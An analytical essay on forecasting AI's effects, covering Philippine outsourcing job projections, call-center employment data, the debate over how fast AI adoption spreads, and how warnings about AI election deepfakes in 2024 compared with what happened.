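In 2022, the Philippine industry association set a target of 2.5 million jobs in the wider outsourcing industry by 2028. It now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, so the new range includes both a small decline and growth. The association attributes the lower forecast to AI, changes in what customers buy, and competition from other countries.

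The original target was $59 billion in revenue, or $23,600 per worker. The new forecast is $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion, or $23,400 to $23,600 per worker. If the association mainly expected AI to let fewer people do the same work, it would probably have forecast higher revenue per worker. It seems more likely that the association expects fewer sales, although AI could also be lowering the prices that customers pay.

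National job figures are hard to interpret because jobs move between countries. The number of US customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in 2026, according to official figures reported by the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). But a US company that moves a call center to Manila lowers the US total and raises the Philippine one without using any AI. Moving a job doesn't change the world total, so the global decline in Revelio's data is better evidence of automation than the US decline.

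Revelio Labs also compared call centers with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together before ChatGPT's release, but afterward call centers stalled or declined while other office work kept growing. A worldwide recession or higher interest rates would probably have affected both, but the comparison doesn't rule out causes specific to call centers, such as ordinary websites that let customers solve problems themselves.

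US policy may soon also affect call center jobs in the Philippines. A bill in Congress and proposals from the communications regulator would discourage companies from moving call centers abroad. The Straits Times notes that clients could postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. If Philippine employment falls in 2027, an analyst could compare jobs serving US clients with jobs serving Australian or British ones. A fall only in the jobs serving US clients would suggest that policy was responsible.

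US call centers lose 30% to 45% of their workers each year, according to Contact Center Pipeline, so a company can shrink quickly by hiring fewer replacements. A forecaster who watched only for layoffs could miss the decline in jobs.

### Whether adoption has a speed limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society. The benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, so faster progress in the lab doesn't lead to equally fast change elsewhere. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

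In a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan gives two reasons why AI adoption takes time. An AI system often has to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organizations, which is slow. Organizations also move slowly when mistakes have serious consequences. A research assistant that writes a bad paragraph does little harm, but a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing costs its user money. As AI takes over some tasks, Narayanan expects jobs to shift toward the tasks it can't do.

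Cotra replies that AI might learn general skills from games, simulations and work inside AI companies, then apply them elsewhere with little extra training. Companies may also use their best systems mostly to develop better AI. The rest of society would then see few effects for years before a sudden change. Cotra adds that the slowest adopters determine when AI has replaced the last job, while the fastest and least scrupulous determine when the first serious harm occurs.

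oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes a related objection, which is that effects can arrive gradually at first without AI being like earlier technologies.

Adoption data partly support both sides, because many individuals adopted language models within three years, while most large firms had not reported using AI in production. According to census figures cited by Iscenko and Curto Millet, fewer than 6% of large US businesses used AI to produce goods or services in late 2023, and 12% did in the third quarter of 2025. In a survey cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 46% of US adults had used language models at work by summer 2025. Some of the difference comes from wording, since the two surveys used different questions.

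The amount of use matters more for the economy than the number of users. Todd estimates that 5.7% of work was AI-assisted at the end of 2025. If AI saves a quarter of the time on that work, it saves about 1.4% of all working time. A saving that small would be hard to find in national statistics, which fits Todd's observation that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

From the same starting point, AI will save about 2.6% of working time at the end of 2028 if the share rises by 1.5 percentage points a year, and about 11% if the share doubles every year. Both views predict the lack of large economic effects so far, so it can't settle the disagreement.

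AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between machines that outperform people at every task and the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues report a survey in which the median dates for the two were 2047 and 2116, a delay of 69 years. In the survey a year earlier, the delay was 104 years. An estimate that falls by a third in a year is a weak basis for planning, and the wording of such questions alone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

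Cotra and Narayanan did agree on one observation that would help, which is AI companies letting AI systems lead teams, make purchases and handle large sums of money. Narayanan would substantially change his views if that began to happen. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's own research partly fits this description, but people still supervise that work, and the company writes software, which AI does unusually well. Similar reports from hospitals or insurers would be a better test of how quickly AI spreads.

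### Warnings about the 2024 elections

Forecasts about public life are harder to check because few statistics exist. In January 2024, before elections in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which almost 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. Many people expected AI-made images and recordings to mislead voters on a large scale.

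Two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. But later studies found no sign that AI had changed the result of a national election. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain found only 27 viral pieces of AI-made content in the British, French and European Parliament elections. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections.

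In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases that journalists had collected from around the world. Half of the 78 had no deceptive purpose. Some campaigns, for example, had openly used AI to translate speeches. For the deceptive cases, they concluded that people could have made similar material cheaply without AI. If so, forecasters correctly predicted that fakes would become cheap but wrongly assumed that the cost of making them had limited deception.

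These studies may have missed some AI content, because fact-checkers can't count what they don't recognize and private messages are hard to observe. The studies found no evidence that AI changed who won, but it may still have changed some votes. The covert chatbot trial by Velez and colleagues suggests that any such effect is hard to detect even in an experiment.

The warnings may also have helped to prevent what they described, which would make them reflexive forecasts. In February 2024, 20 technology companies agreed to act against deceptive AI content in elections, and the US communications regulator declared robocalls with AI-generated voices illegal. OpenAI said that in the month before the US election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates. Many of these were probably jokes, and anyone determined to deceive could have used a freely available model without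 these limits.

A simple calculation shows how much the quiet outcome should change someone's mind. Suppose a person in early 2024 thought it equally likely that the danger was real and that it was exaggerated. If it was exaggerated, the chance of a quiet year was 95%. If it was real, precautions had a 40% chance of preventing visible harm. After a quiet year, the probability that the danger was exaggerated rises from 50% to

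0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70%

If the precautions had an 80% chance of working, it rises only to 54%. People who disagree about how likely the precautions were to work will therefore draw different conclusions from the same elections.

Comparing cases with different precautions would better test whether precautions prevented the harm. If they did, AI deception should have been more effective in countries with weak rules, in languages that companies moderate poorly, and when people used freely available models. The simple fakes that people made without AI are evidence against precautions as the main explanation, because limits on AI tools did nothing to stop them.
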